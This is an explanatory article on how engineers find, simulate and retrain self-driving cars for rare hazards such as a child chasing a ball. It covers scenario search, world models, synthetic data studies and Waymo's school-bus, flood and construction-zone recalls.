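The car that ignores the ball hits the child at only three of the ten delays in the script. An engineer who tested only a two-second delay would see that slowing for the ball turns a 22 mph crash into a safe stop, and she might think she had solved the problem. But the slower car takes longer to reach the danger point, so it is still approaching when the child comes after three seconds, and it hits the child. To avoid that collision, it has to keep slowing as it nears the gap between the parked cars.

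A search program can find such cases without trying every variation. It runs a few, measures how close the car came to the child in each, picks new values near the most dangerous ones, and repeats. It would settle on delays around 2.5 seconds for the first car and around three seconds for the improved car, so it has to run again after each round of training. Engineers can also use selective sampling to estimate a failure rate from fewer runs, if they correct for how rarely the chosen cases occur on the road.

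A program that searches only for collisions soon finds unavoidable or unrealistic ones. If a child appears one metre in front of the bumper, no car can stop in time, and a car trained on many such runs may learn to swerve when there is no danger. Searches that control another vehicle have the same problem. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which an earlier search method, SEAL, sends a vehicle across the lane towards the edge of the road, a move few real drivers would make, and the car runs into its side.

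### Using real crashes to guide the search

As a remedy, Stoler and colleagues propose Real-world Crash Grounding (RCG), which selects behaviour that is dangerous in the way real crashes are. They started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of traffic accidents and removed those with poor tracking, unavoidable collisions or too little footage before the event. This left 144 scenarios, from which they recovered the paths of 385 road users. They labelled each road user's behaviour as safe, neutral or unsafe, depending on whether it had made the danger worse.

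A network that had already learned from ordinary driving then converts each path, together with the surrounding traffic, into a short list of numbers. Training pulls the lists for similar behaviour together and pushes safe and unsafe behaviour apart. To build a new scenario, RCG proceeds as follows:

1. A second network proposes 32 plausible paths for another vehicle in a recorded scene.
2. The program keeps the six that come closest to the paths the car took in earlier runs.
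3. For each of the six, it calculates the average distance between its list of numbers and those of the most similar unsafe examples, eight or 15 of them depending on the version.
4. It selects the path with the smallest distance.

Stoler and colleagues added this selection to SEAL and to another search method, CAT. They trained a simulated driver on the resulting scenarios and tested it in seven settings, some unmodified and some made more dangerous. The table gives the averages.

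| Training scenarios | Success | Crash | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes, no added danger | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with RCG | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with RCG | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 9.2% is relative; in absolute terms, RCG raised the success rate by three to four percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from the driver leaving the road less often, and the crash rate hardly changed. Training on CAT's scenarios cut crashes by about ten points, but the driver also left the road about ten points more often, which offset most of the benefit.

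The scenarios chosen with RCG were also easier. Simulated drivers succeeded in 39% of those made by SEAL with RCG and 33% of those made by SEAL alone, yet the easier set produced the better driver. This is useful evidence against making every training scenario as hard as possible, but weak evidence about real cars, because all the tests were in simulation, the results varied a lot between the four training runs, and even the best driver failed more than half the time. These videos show vehicle accidents, so an engineer would need footage of children running into roads to apply the method to the ball and the child.

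### Rebuilding a filmed street in 3D

A scripted street looks like a video game, and a network that drives well in it may do worse with real camera images. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by turning recordings of a real street into a 3D scene. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a huge number of soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until images of them rendered from the original camera positions match the footage. Engineers can then move the camera, change the car's speed and add other road users. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, uses a broadly similar method to rebuild objects and backgrounds from its camera and lidar data, and reuses them in new dangerous scenarios.

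The reconstruction contains only what the cameras recorded. According to Waymo, the picture breaks down if the simulated car's route differs too much from the original. The same limit applies to the example of the ball and the child. The cameras did not record what was behind the parked van, so the engineer has to invent the child standing there. If the engineer moves the van, the pavement behind it has to be invented too.

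Reconstruction can also use ordinary dashcam videos, although a single moving camera cannot distinguish a small scene nearby from a large one far away. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) solves this by matching each video to Google Street View images of the same place, whose positions are known. On a small dataset with precise measurements, the median error in the car's recovered position was within 10 centimetres, though the whole scene could be several metres out of place on the map.

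They converted 4,375 videos of American roadworks into 4,244 scenes from 17 cities. To check the scenes, they replayed each real drive in the simulator. None of the drivers had caused an accident, so a poor driving score probably meant there was a mistake in the reconstruction or the map. About half of the scenes, 2,201, scored above 90 out of 100. The same check would not work for a video that ends with a car hitting a child, because a perfect reconstruction would also get a poor score.

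Ghosh and colleagues then tested planning software developed on ordinary driving. The three planners that relied only on learning scored between 18 and 33 out of 100, one built on hand-written rules scored 53, and one that combined learning with rules scored 57.5. All of them received exact positions instead of images, so poor vision cannot explain the results. They often failed to make the lane changes that the roadworks required. Rebuilt scenes can therefore reveal a gap in a planner's training without anyone scripting the situation, as long as someone has filmed it.

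### Generating the scene with a world model

A world model is a neural network that simulates how a scene would look and develop. It learns this from video, so nobody has to model the street by hand or write rules for the traffic. It can also fill in the pavement hidden behind a van, though it generates a plausible version rather than reproducing the real one.

Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. The company built it on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that had learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control it in three ways:

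- **Driving actions:** they can change what the Waymo does in a recorded drive and generate the consequences.
- **Scene layout:** they can place road users, choose how they behave, and alter the road or the traffic lights.
- **Language:** they can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, or describe a whole new scene.

To simulate a child following a ball, an engineer could start with a recorded street, place a child behind a van with the layout control, change the time to dusk with a written instruction, and then vary the car's speed. The model can also convert dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded at the same scene. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, but they don't include a ball.

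Mobileye's generator, Genario, starts with a weakness that Meteor has found. According to Mobileye, Genario then creates photorealistic scenes that vary the obstacle's shape, size and position, as well as the road, light and weather. For example, if Meteor found that a model overlooked small objects near parked cars, Genario could produce scenes with balls of many sizes in rain, glare and darkness. Mobileye says it does not intend the generated scenes to replace real data.

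The Chinese company Baidu, which operates the Apollo Go robotaxi service, presented Apollo World on November 3, 2026. This closed-loop simulator can simulate a complete trip from pick-up to drop-off, with AI-controlled cars and pedestrians that react to the robotaxi. IT之家's *用 AI 教 AI 开车，百度 Apollo World 世界模型亮相* gives Baidu's criteria for a world model. Events have to follow from earlier ones, and the scene has to respond to the car's actions. The model should also obey physics, stay stable over long simulations and run in real time. Liang Wang, Baidu's chief architect for driving, said such a model is meant to test the safety of autonomous driving, not to generate videos.

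Lucia (2026), in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*, reports that each new version of Baidu's driving model needs more than 700,000 kilometres of road testing on average. The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* reports that Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres a day. At that rate, it could simulate 700,000 kilometres in a week, but the 384 million runs of the ball and the child, at about 200 metres each, would take roughly two years.

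What these companies have demonstrated goes well beyond what they have measured in public.

| System | Demonstrated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | Camera and lidar scenes of rare events, altered versions of real drives | Waymo cites internal benchmarks for realism but gives no figures |
| Genario | Variations of known failures in different weather and light | No results in Mobileye's announcement |
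| Apollo World | Complete trips with traffic that reacts | Volume of simulated driving, but no comparison with real driving |

None of the three announcements reports how often a car made a mistake before and after training on generated scenes. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo responded to critics' doubts by pointing to its safety record, including 13 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers over 127 million miles. That record is strong evidence that the service as a whole is safe, but it doesn't show how much the world model contributed.

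### World models that leave out the crash

A world model learns what usually happens next, and in most recorded driving nothing bad happens. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam footage from the last moments before real accidents. A collision followed in every case, but the models often generated a future without one.

This fault could ruin a simulation of the ball and the child. Suppose the car drives past the ball at a steady 25 mph, and the world model generates a child who stops at the kerb. The run ends without a collision, so training rewards the car for ignoring the ball.

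The researchers built a new model and trained it on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and accident video, including 6,194 crash clips. They gave extra weight to errors in the parts of the picture showing other road users, because ordinary training weights errors equally across the picture, which lets trees and buildings dominate the total. The new model predicted imminent collisions more faithfully and rarely generated collisions in routine driving.

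To test the model on unfamiliar footage, the team drove a van at low speed on a controlled route in Wisconsin while a pedestrian dummy crossed on a wheeled cart. They then used the model to compare possible paths for the van at selected moments. The model worked without any training on the van's own recordings, which is encouraging. However, the dummy was visible, and in the ball example the model would also have to generate a child who is still out of sight.

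Small errors also accumulate in long simulations, because a world model generates each moment from the ones before it. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, list drift and invented detail among the main weaknesses of these models and warn that more realistic pictures do not necessarily lead to safer driving. If a simulated child runs behind a van and comes out two seconds later in a different coat, the change would look like a minor visual fault, but the car might treat her as a new person, with no record of her earlier movement.

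### Waabi's case for training mainly in simulation

Waabi's strategy centres on simulation. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that no fleet can rely on meeting every dangerous situation. She writes in *Simulator realism* (2025) that human drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would take a year to drive that far. She told Observer that even the 10 billion miles Tesla has collected are not enough for a system that turns sensor data directly into actions, but that a system that can reason needs far fewer examples.

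This argument depends on the simulator being realistic, and Waabi has published a measurement. It recreates a real drive in its simulator, Waabi World, lets the same software drive again and compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100

Waabi World scores 99.7% on a measure of how closely the truck's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road. This measure has an advantage over judging the pictures by eye, because a difference in the sensor data, the computer's delay, the gear changes or another driver's behaviour can affect the result.

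The average can still hide errors in rare events. A simulator that was perfect in 98.5% of the tests and 20% off in the other 1.5% would also score 99.7%. The five examples Urtasun shows are lane changes and merges, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Waabi compares drives in pieces of about 20 seconds, since no simulator can match complex real traffic for long. That is long enough for a child to follow a ball into the road, but Waabi can score a scene only if it has also happened in reality. For a rare event, the obvious solution is to stage it with a dummy, recreate the staged run in the simulator and publish a separate score.

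Waabi also tests a real truck in simulated traffic. Its *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes how the company alters the truck's camera and lidar data in real time on a test track, so that the software responds to pedestrians and vehicles that aren't there. The truck's brakes, tyres and computer are real and nobody is in danger, but the child's appearance and behaviour would still have to be invented.

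Urtasun told Observer that Waabi can mathematically prove that driving in its simulator is equivalent to driving in the real world. The published score is good evidence of similarity only in the situations tested. Waabi's trucks still carry safety drivers on public roads in Texas, and the company has postponed its driverless launch from the end of 2025 to early 2027. Urtasun attributes the delay to Volvo's validation of the truck. Until the launch, there is no driverless record on public roads to test her claim against.

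### Do simulated events improve real driving?

Xiao and colleagues added 47,553 simulated samples to 28,130 real ones from the nuScenes dataset. The simulated samples covered 13 types of rare event, including pedestrians stepping out and vehicles cutting in. They also included difficult conditions far more often than the real samples did, with 41% at night compared with 12%, and 54% in turns compared with 11%.

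They then measured how far the model's planned path was from the recorded one over three seconds of real driving, and how often the plan would have led to a collision. For comparison, they trained another version on simulated scenes with the same mix of conditions as nuScenes.

| Training data | Path error, easy conditions | Path error, hard conditions | Planned collisions, hard conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
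| Real only | 0.61 m | 1.29 m | 1.77% |
| Real plus ordinary simulated scenes | 0.52 m | 1.07 m | 1.74% |
| Real plus difficult simulated scenes | 0.55 m | 0.67 m | 0.96% |

Adding the difficult scenes nearly halved both measures in hard conditions, while adding ordinary simulated scenes barely changed the collision figure. This strongly suggests that the choice of scenes mattered as well as the amount of data. The model also did slightly better overall with a quarter of the real data plus the difficult scenes than with all the real data and no simulation.

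The headline improvement of about 50% needs several qualifications. "Hard conditions" here means night, rain and turns, which are common on real roads. Xiao and colleagues show example paths for rare events but give no separate score for them. The test compared the model's plans with a fixed recording, so those plans never affected what happened next. The improvement is also measured from a weak baseline. Trained on real data alone, the model had an error of 1.29 metres in hard conditions, compared with 0.88 for VAD, an older end-to-end model. Its final error of 0.67 metres is about 24% lower than VAD's.

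Simulated data also helped much less when the model had no input distinguishing it from real data. VAD's error in hard conditions fell by only about 1% when Xiao and colleagues added the same simulated scenes. Their own model receives a sentence stating the city and whether the scene is real or simulated, along with each camera's position and optics. The camera information made the larger difference, cutting the overall error from 0.86 metres to 0.56. On NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, the simulated scenes raised the finished model's score only from 84.6 to 85.6.

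Zeng and colleagues found that earlier studies of generated images had often compared detectors with unequal amounts of training. One detector trained on generated images and then on real ones, while the other trained only once on the real images, so the first had twice as much training. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the training for the detector that used only real images, its average precision was 38.4, above all five of the earlier generation methods in their comparison, which scored from 35.4 to 38.1.

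Their own method did better with far fewer images. Adding 420 edited samples to the 28,130 real ones raised the score from 34.5 to 36.1 after normal training. After twice as much training, which makes the comparison fairer, the gain was only 0.3 points, from 38.4 to 38.7. The results show that a few well-placed examples can help more than thousands of generic ones. But the scores are for detecting ordinary classes of object, so they don't measure whether a car would respond better to a ball.

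*Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies closed-loop driving. A model trained on real recordings drove poorly even in simulated versions of the same scenes, and adding scenes built with Gaussian splatting to its training data made it drive more sensibly. That supports using simulation to teach a car what happens when it departs from the recorded path, which recordings alone can't do. A test in real traffic would be more convincing but much harder to arrange for rare and dangerous events.

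Targeted simulation probably improves performance in difficult conditions that the real data under-represents, but there is little public evidence on whether it helps with events as rare as a child following a ball.

### Scenes nobody thought to create

A generator can produce thousands of clips with very little variety. Zeng and colleagues criticize earlier generators for depending on the layouts of existing scenes, which limits the positions and shapes they can produce. An engineer might request 10,000 clips of a ball and a child and get the same five children running the same way past different houses. She can check for this with the Good–Turing estimate from the previous section. If she sorts the clips by how the child moves and almost no type of movement appears only once, the generator has probably already produced nearly every type it can, even though real children also move in other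 ways.

She also has to know what to ask for, and she can't request a ball and a child unless someone has thought of them. Having a world model generate streets at random would help little, because balls would appear about as rarely as they do in its training videos. Genario reduces this problem by starting from observed failures, but it never receives the failures that Meteor misses. Koopman told Axios that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard.

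He also objected to using AI-generated data to develop an AI driver: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, called it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. She predicted that this will cause deaths. That prediction is hard to assess, but the example of the ball and the child shows how it could happen. If the generator always sends the child out within two seconds of the ball, the car that slows to 17 mph will pass every simulated test but still hit a child who comes out after three seconds.

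## Retraining on rare events, and fixes that did not hold

Suppose the engineer now has 1,000 clips of a ball rolling into the road, some recorded and some simulated, each paired with a path on which the car slows from 25 to 17 mph. If she adds them to a training set of 10 million clips, they make up one ten-thousandth of it and the network will hardly change. She has to give them more influence, and every way of doing that can make the car drive worse in other situations.

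### Giving the clips more weight

She can oversample the ball clips, which means drawing them for training more often than their share of the data. She can also weight the loss, which means drawing them at the natural rate and multiplying their error by a fixed number. On average the two methods have the same effect. If the clips make up a fraction *p* of the data and each one counts *w* times, their share of the training becomes

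*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

| Weight on each ball clip | Ball clips' share of training | Times each ball clip comes up in 10 million draws, if oversampled | Planned speed for a distant ball or bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 24.9 mph |
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 21.0 mph |
| 1,000 | 9% | 909 | 17.7 mph |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 17.1 mph |

With a weight of 1,000, the network trains on each ball clip about 900 times and on a typical ordinary clip about once. At that rate, a network with billions of internal numbers can memorise 1,000 clips, including details such as the parked cars, which is called overfitting. To detect it, the engineer keeps 200 of the clips out of training and compares how the car responds to the two sets. If it slows in 98% of the training clips and 60% of the others, the network has mostly memorised the training clips. The 200 clips must come from streets that don't appear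 in the training clips, because a network that had memorised a street could also do well on a second clip of it.

The last column of the table, on false alarms, assumes that the network can't distinguish a distant ball from a plastic bag, and that for every clip of a ball the data contains 99 of a bag that the driver passed at 25 mph. If the loss is the squared difference in speed, the network minimizes it by planning the weighted average of the speeds driven in the two kinds of clip. Without extra weight on the ball clips, it barely slows for a ball, and with a weight of 1,000 it slows for every bag.

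Slowing for every bag can be reasonable. One in 100 of these objects is a ball, and on the earlier assumption a child follows one ball in 100, so the chance of a child is 1 in 10,000. With the harm figures used earlier, slowing gently is worthwhile when that chance is above about 1 in 100,000, so the car should slow until it is close enough to recognise the bag. But if the drivers in the ball clips had stopped hard, the same weight would produce near-emergency stops for litter, which those figures justify only when the chance of a child is above 1 in 50. The engineer can measure this by replaying ordinary driving and counting how often per 1,000 miles the car slows where the human didn't and no danger followed. She should count gentle slowing and hard braking separately.

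Weighting the loss also makes training less stable than oversampling does. At the natural rate, about one in ten batches of 1,000 clips contains a ball. With a weight of 1,000, that single clip counts as much as the other 999 together, and the training update shifts the network sharply towards whatever that clip happens to show. Oversampling puts about 90 ball clips in every batch.

### Fine-tuning a finished network

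Retraining on 10 million clips is slow and expensive, so engineers often fine-tune instead. They continue training the finished network for a short time, mainly on the new clips and with smaller adjustments. The network can lose older skills this way, because the internal numbers that control slowing for a ball also help control merging and turning. Fine-tuning changes these numbers, and it includes few clips of merging or turning to correct changes that make those skills worse. Engineers can reduce the damage by mixing in old clips or by leaving most of the internal numbers fixed.

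An average score can hide a decline in one skill. If the engineer tests 200 types of situation and the success rate on left turns across traffic falls from 98% to 80%, the average over all 200 falls by only 0.09 percentage points. A small improvement elsewhere would cancel that out. She has to run the same tests before and after retraining and compare the results for each type of situation separately.

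### Learning by trial and error in simulation

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a recorded path. The network drives through a simulated scene several times with slightly different actions, and a program scores each run for safety, comfort and progress. Training then makes the actions in the better runs more likely. A car can learn this way to keep slowing as it nears a gap between parked cars, even if no recorded driver did so.

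Training in simulation can miss rare events too. If a child follows one simulated ball in 100 and each update uses 50 runs, about 60% of the updates will contain no child. In those updates, holding 25 mph scores best because it loses no time. The engineer can put a child in half of the runs, then multiply the scores of runs with a child by 0.02 and the scores of the others by 1.98. This keeps the average trade-off between delay and injury the same, but nearly every update now contains runs with and without a child.

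The network typically goes wrong by exploiting whatever the score leaves out. If the simulator has no car behind, an emergency stop adds a few seconds to the trip and never causes a rear-end collision, so the network learns to make one for every ball, bag and branch. Counting how often the car brakes hard in ordinary driving also reveals this. A second check is to run the same scenes in a different simulator, or on a closed road with a dummy. If the score rises only in the simulator used for training, the network has learned that simulator's quirks.

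### Scenario boosting

All of these methods leave the engineer to decide which events deserve extra weight. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to let the model's own errors decide. Their starting point is boosting, a classic method by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire that repeatedly finds the examples a model gets wrong, gives them more weight and trains again. The two Mobileye executives compare three things that training could try to make small:

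- the average error over all clips, which is the usual goal
- the error on the single worst clip, which is how they describe the goal of boosting
- the average error on the worst scenario that someone can name, which is Meteor's goal and which they call scenario boosting

In a hypothetical set of a million clips, 1,000 show a ball. The model's path is off by 2 metres in the ball clips and by 0.1 metres in the rest, except for one ordinary clip in which a positioning fault has put the recorded path 50 metres off the road. The average error across all clips is about 0.102 metres. Correcting the model's path in every ball clip would lower the average only to 0.100 metres.

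Training that concentrates on the worst clip will focus on the one with the positioning fault, and the model can reduce its error on that clip only by planning to leave the road. Repeating the process makes this worse, because the clip's weight keeps growing. If each round doubled the weight of every clip the model got wrong, this clip would weigh as much as about a million ordinary ones after 20 rounds. Real driving data contains many wrong labels because software produces most of the labels, so increasing the weight of single clips is hardly usable.

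Averaging within a scenario solves this problem. If the faulty clip belongs to a group of 10,000 clips of quiet streets in daylight, it raises that group's average error only from 0.1 to about 0.105 metres. The ball scenario, at 2 metres, then clearly has the largest error, so training focuses on it. Unlike Meteor, classic boosting is also limited to the clips already in the training set.

The averaging removes only random errors, though. Suppose 70% of the recorded drivers held 25 mph past the ball. After three seconds, they would be about 7 metres ahead of a car that slows. A model that correctly slows would have an average error of 4.9 metres in this scenario, while one that keeps going at 25 mph would have an error of only 2.1 metres. Scenario boosting would then train the model not to slow, unless somebody had corrected the recorded paths first. It could also concentrate training on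 scenarios in which good drivers differ, such as a fork where half go left, because the error there stays high whatever the model learns.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate the method with scenes such as passengers spilling out of a bus and an aeroplane on the road, but they give no results. In the Li Auto study, adding clips of one rare manoeuvre reduced the error on that manoeuvre, which supports adding clips of a named scenario. Testing scenario boosting itself would require comparing it with training on the same number of clips chosen by a simpler rule, and checking that performance on other scenarios didn't get worse.

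### The school-bus recall

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's repeated attempts to make its cars do so are the best public example of how hard it can be to correct a driving system.

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the stop arm. The agency opened an investigation in October. In Austin, the school district had documented 19 violations by November 20. In one, according to MPR News' *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was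 still in the road.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and these had not caused this problem before. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road. By this account, the cars had recognised the bus, but an update made for another purpose had made them less reliable at stopping and waiting for it.

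Waymo found the fault in October and corrected the software in all affected cars between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for the bus. On December 10 Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which required no further work because the cars already had the update. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

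School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin counted five more violations between November 5, when Waymo told the district that the updates were in place, and November 20. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but that can't explain the violations that followed. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations came afterwards, bringing the total to 24 by mid-January.

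The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo declined, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said every car had the remedy, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times. Reuters cites 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, roughly the counts of late 2025. Even with later cases included, most of those the two school districts have published date from before the update or shortly after it, so NHTSA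 has probably counted many others. Its total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The fix may have reduced violations even though most of them came after it. Suppose the cars committed ten violations a month for two months before the fix and three a month for nine school months after it. The rate would have fallen by 70%, yet 27 of the 47 violations would have come after the fix. NHTSA's statement shows that violations continued after the fix, but measuring any improvement would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

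### What caused the later violations?

NHTSA has not yet determined the cause. Koopman doubts that Waymo's explanation covers even the earlier incidents. He points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down, whereas the recall describes cars that stopped or were stopping and then set off again. Austin's transport director also said that some cars didn't stop at all. If they are right, at least some of the cars had another fault, which correcting the priorities would not have fixed.

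One later incident certainly had another cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Koopman suggests more broadly that end-to-end models will drive well in normal conditions, but that engineers will struggle to remove a particular bad habit because nobody can tell which training data will change it. He says he is speculating. The timing fits his explanation, since the trouble appeared suddenly after a software release and persisted after Waymo had collected extra data on buses. But Waymo has not disclosed how much of its driving software is end-to-end, and the cause it reported to NHTSA, a changed prediction that upset a priority between two goals, could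 just as well occur in a system built from separate parts. Waymo also began installing the correction six days after deciding on it, which suggests a targeted change more than a long struggle with training data.

His conjecture would be much stronger if Waymo's records showed that the cars had trained on thousands of bus clips and still failed on new clips of the same kind. Failures on kinds of bus or street that the training clips didn't cover would suggest an ordinary gap in the data.

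### Waymo's record near school buses

In reply to the November 2026 query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Some violations may have gone uncited, because most districts have few cameras to record them. All of Austin's buses have cameras, however, and Waymo's cars there were committing about 1.5 violations a week the previous autumn, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. At that rate, they would have committed 30 violations in 20 school weeks. If Waymo's statement is complete, its cars now do much better in Austin than they did that autumn.

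The company had already said in December 2025 that its November updates made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, but it published no rates to support this. It also cited its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians, but passing a school bus rarely causes a crash, so that rate doesn't measure how well the cars obey this law.

Koopman's comparison instead favored human drivers. The 24 violations in Austin came from a fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars, while he estimated about 1 per 100 for human drivers. This is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi spends far more time on the road. With the mileages assumed earlier, 200 miles a day for a robotaxi and 30 for a private car, the twelvefold gap shrinks to about twofold. Most of the 24 violations also date from before the update reached every car. His other point, about repeat violations, is harder to answer. An Austin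 police official said about 98% of drivers who received one of these tickets in the first semester didn't receive a second. Waymo's cars all run essentially the same software, and they continued to commit violations for months.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

More examples help if the car doesn't recognise a hazard, but much less if it recognises the hazard and gives something else priority. Suppose a car detects the ball, predicts that a child may follow and still holds 25 mph because a van is close behind. A thousand more clips of balls on empty streets won't teach it what to do about the van. An engineer can test for this by replaying the failure in a simulator without the van. If the car now slows, its priorities were wrong, but if it still holds its speed, it probably didn't recognise the hazard.

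Waymo's two other recalls of 2026 show both kinds of fault. On April 20, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

The car had therefore noticed the hazard but responded wrongly. It may still have lacked the data to judge the water's depth, because a shallow puddle and a deep flood can look alike from the surface. Slowing without stopping resembles the blended speed for a ball or a bag, a compromise that suits a puddle but is dangerous in a flood. It is unclear from the report whether the response was learned or written by hand.

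As a first remedy that same day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain without retraining them, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads where flooding was likely. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. The permanent remedy was still under development on May 11, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The restrictions were apparently not tight enough. That month Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Koopman had similarly argued that the cars should avoid school buses until the software was ready.

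The construction-zone recall, of 3,871 vehicles, involved a failure to recognise the hazard as well as wrong priorities. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events:

- In Phoenix in April, six cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. The cars did not recognise the signs, which points to missing data or weak perception.
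- In the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, seven cars drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed this to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

The "and/or" makes it unclear how many of the seven cars had recognised the zone. Better recognition alone might not have been enough, since the planners that Ghosh and colleagues tested often failed at roadworks even when they received the exact position of everything. Waymo's new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo began installing the software on June 16 and started to resume freeway driving on June 25.

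On November 5 three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. The company said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and it continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Neither Waymo nor the department appears to have said publicly whether the three cars missed the closure or recognised it and drove in anyway. The department will keep the ban in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the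 fault.

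## Reasoning about situations never seen in training

Retraining works only on events that someone has recorded or simulated. Most learner drivers have never seen a child chase a ball into the road, but they slow down for the ball because they know that children play with balls. A car with the same knowledge would not need a recording of the event. Liu and Feng list better reasoning as one of three possible ways to deal with the rarity of dangerous events, and note that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours.

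### The common-sense argument

In an essay first published by Aeon on May 31, 2019, and later by The Next Web, Santa Fe Institute professor Melanie Mitchell doubted that more training data or explicit rules would prepare cars for unusual situations. She thought they needed "core knowledge", which people are born with or pick up by living in the world. By about five months, babies expect an object to go on existing when it is hidden, and they know that people and animals can change how objects move. A driver who sees a ball roll out from behind a van applies both ideas by assuming that somebody set it moving and is still there.

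Researchers had long tried to write such knowledge down as lists of facts. Mitchell thought this might never work, because much of it is unwritten and people are not conscious of having it. She proposed machines that learn by exploring, more like babies do.

Language models instead learned from enormous amounts of text. Her objection is weaker for the ball than for most common sense, because people have written about the ball many times, and the training data of a model trained on the web almost certainly includes it. They have written much less about how many seconds the child is behind the ball, or how far a car should slow. Her warning that developers might train a program to pass a test of infant common sense without giving it any general intelligence has held up better. A model that gives the right answer about the ball may similarly have memorised a famous example.

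### Has anyone tested a model on the ball?

No published test seems to check directly whether a driving model predicts that a child may follow a ball into the street. Such a test would give the model video of a ball rolling into an empty street, and then of the same street with a plastic bag instead. The model should predict a child only in the first case, and its planned path should slow the car.

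The test closest to the example of the ball and the child is by Liu and colleagues, in which models see a clue before the danger appears. In 153 of the 523 scenarios, the danger is a road user hidden from view, as the child is. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score for naming the danger in these scenarios from 0.27 to 0.45. That is encouraging, but the figure includes scenarios the model had trained on. For hidden road users at crossings and intersections, the score fell from 0.41 to 0.29, and the researchers found that the model often misjudged how its own car was approaching.

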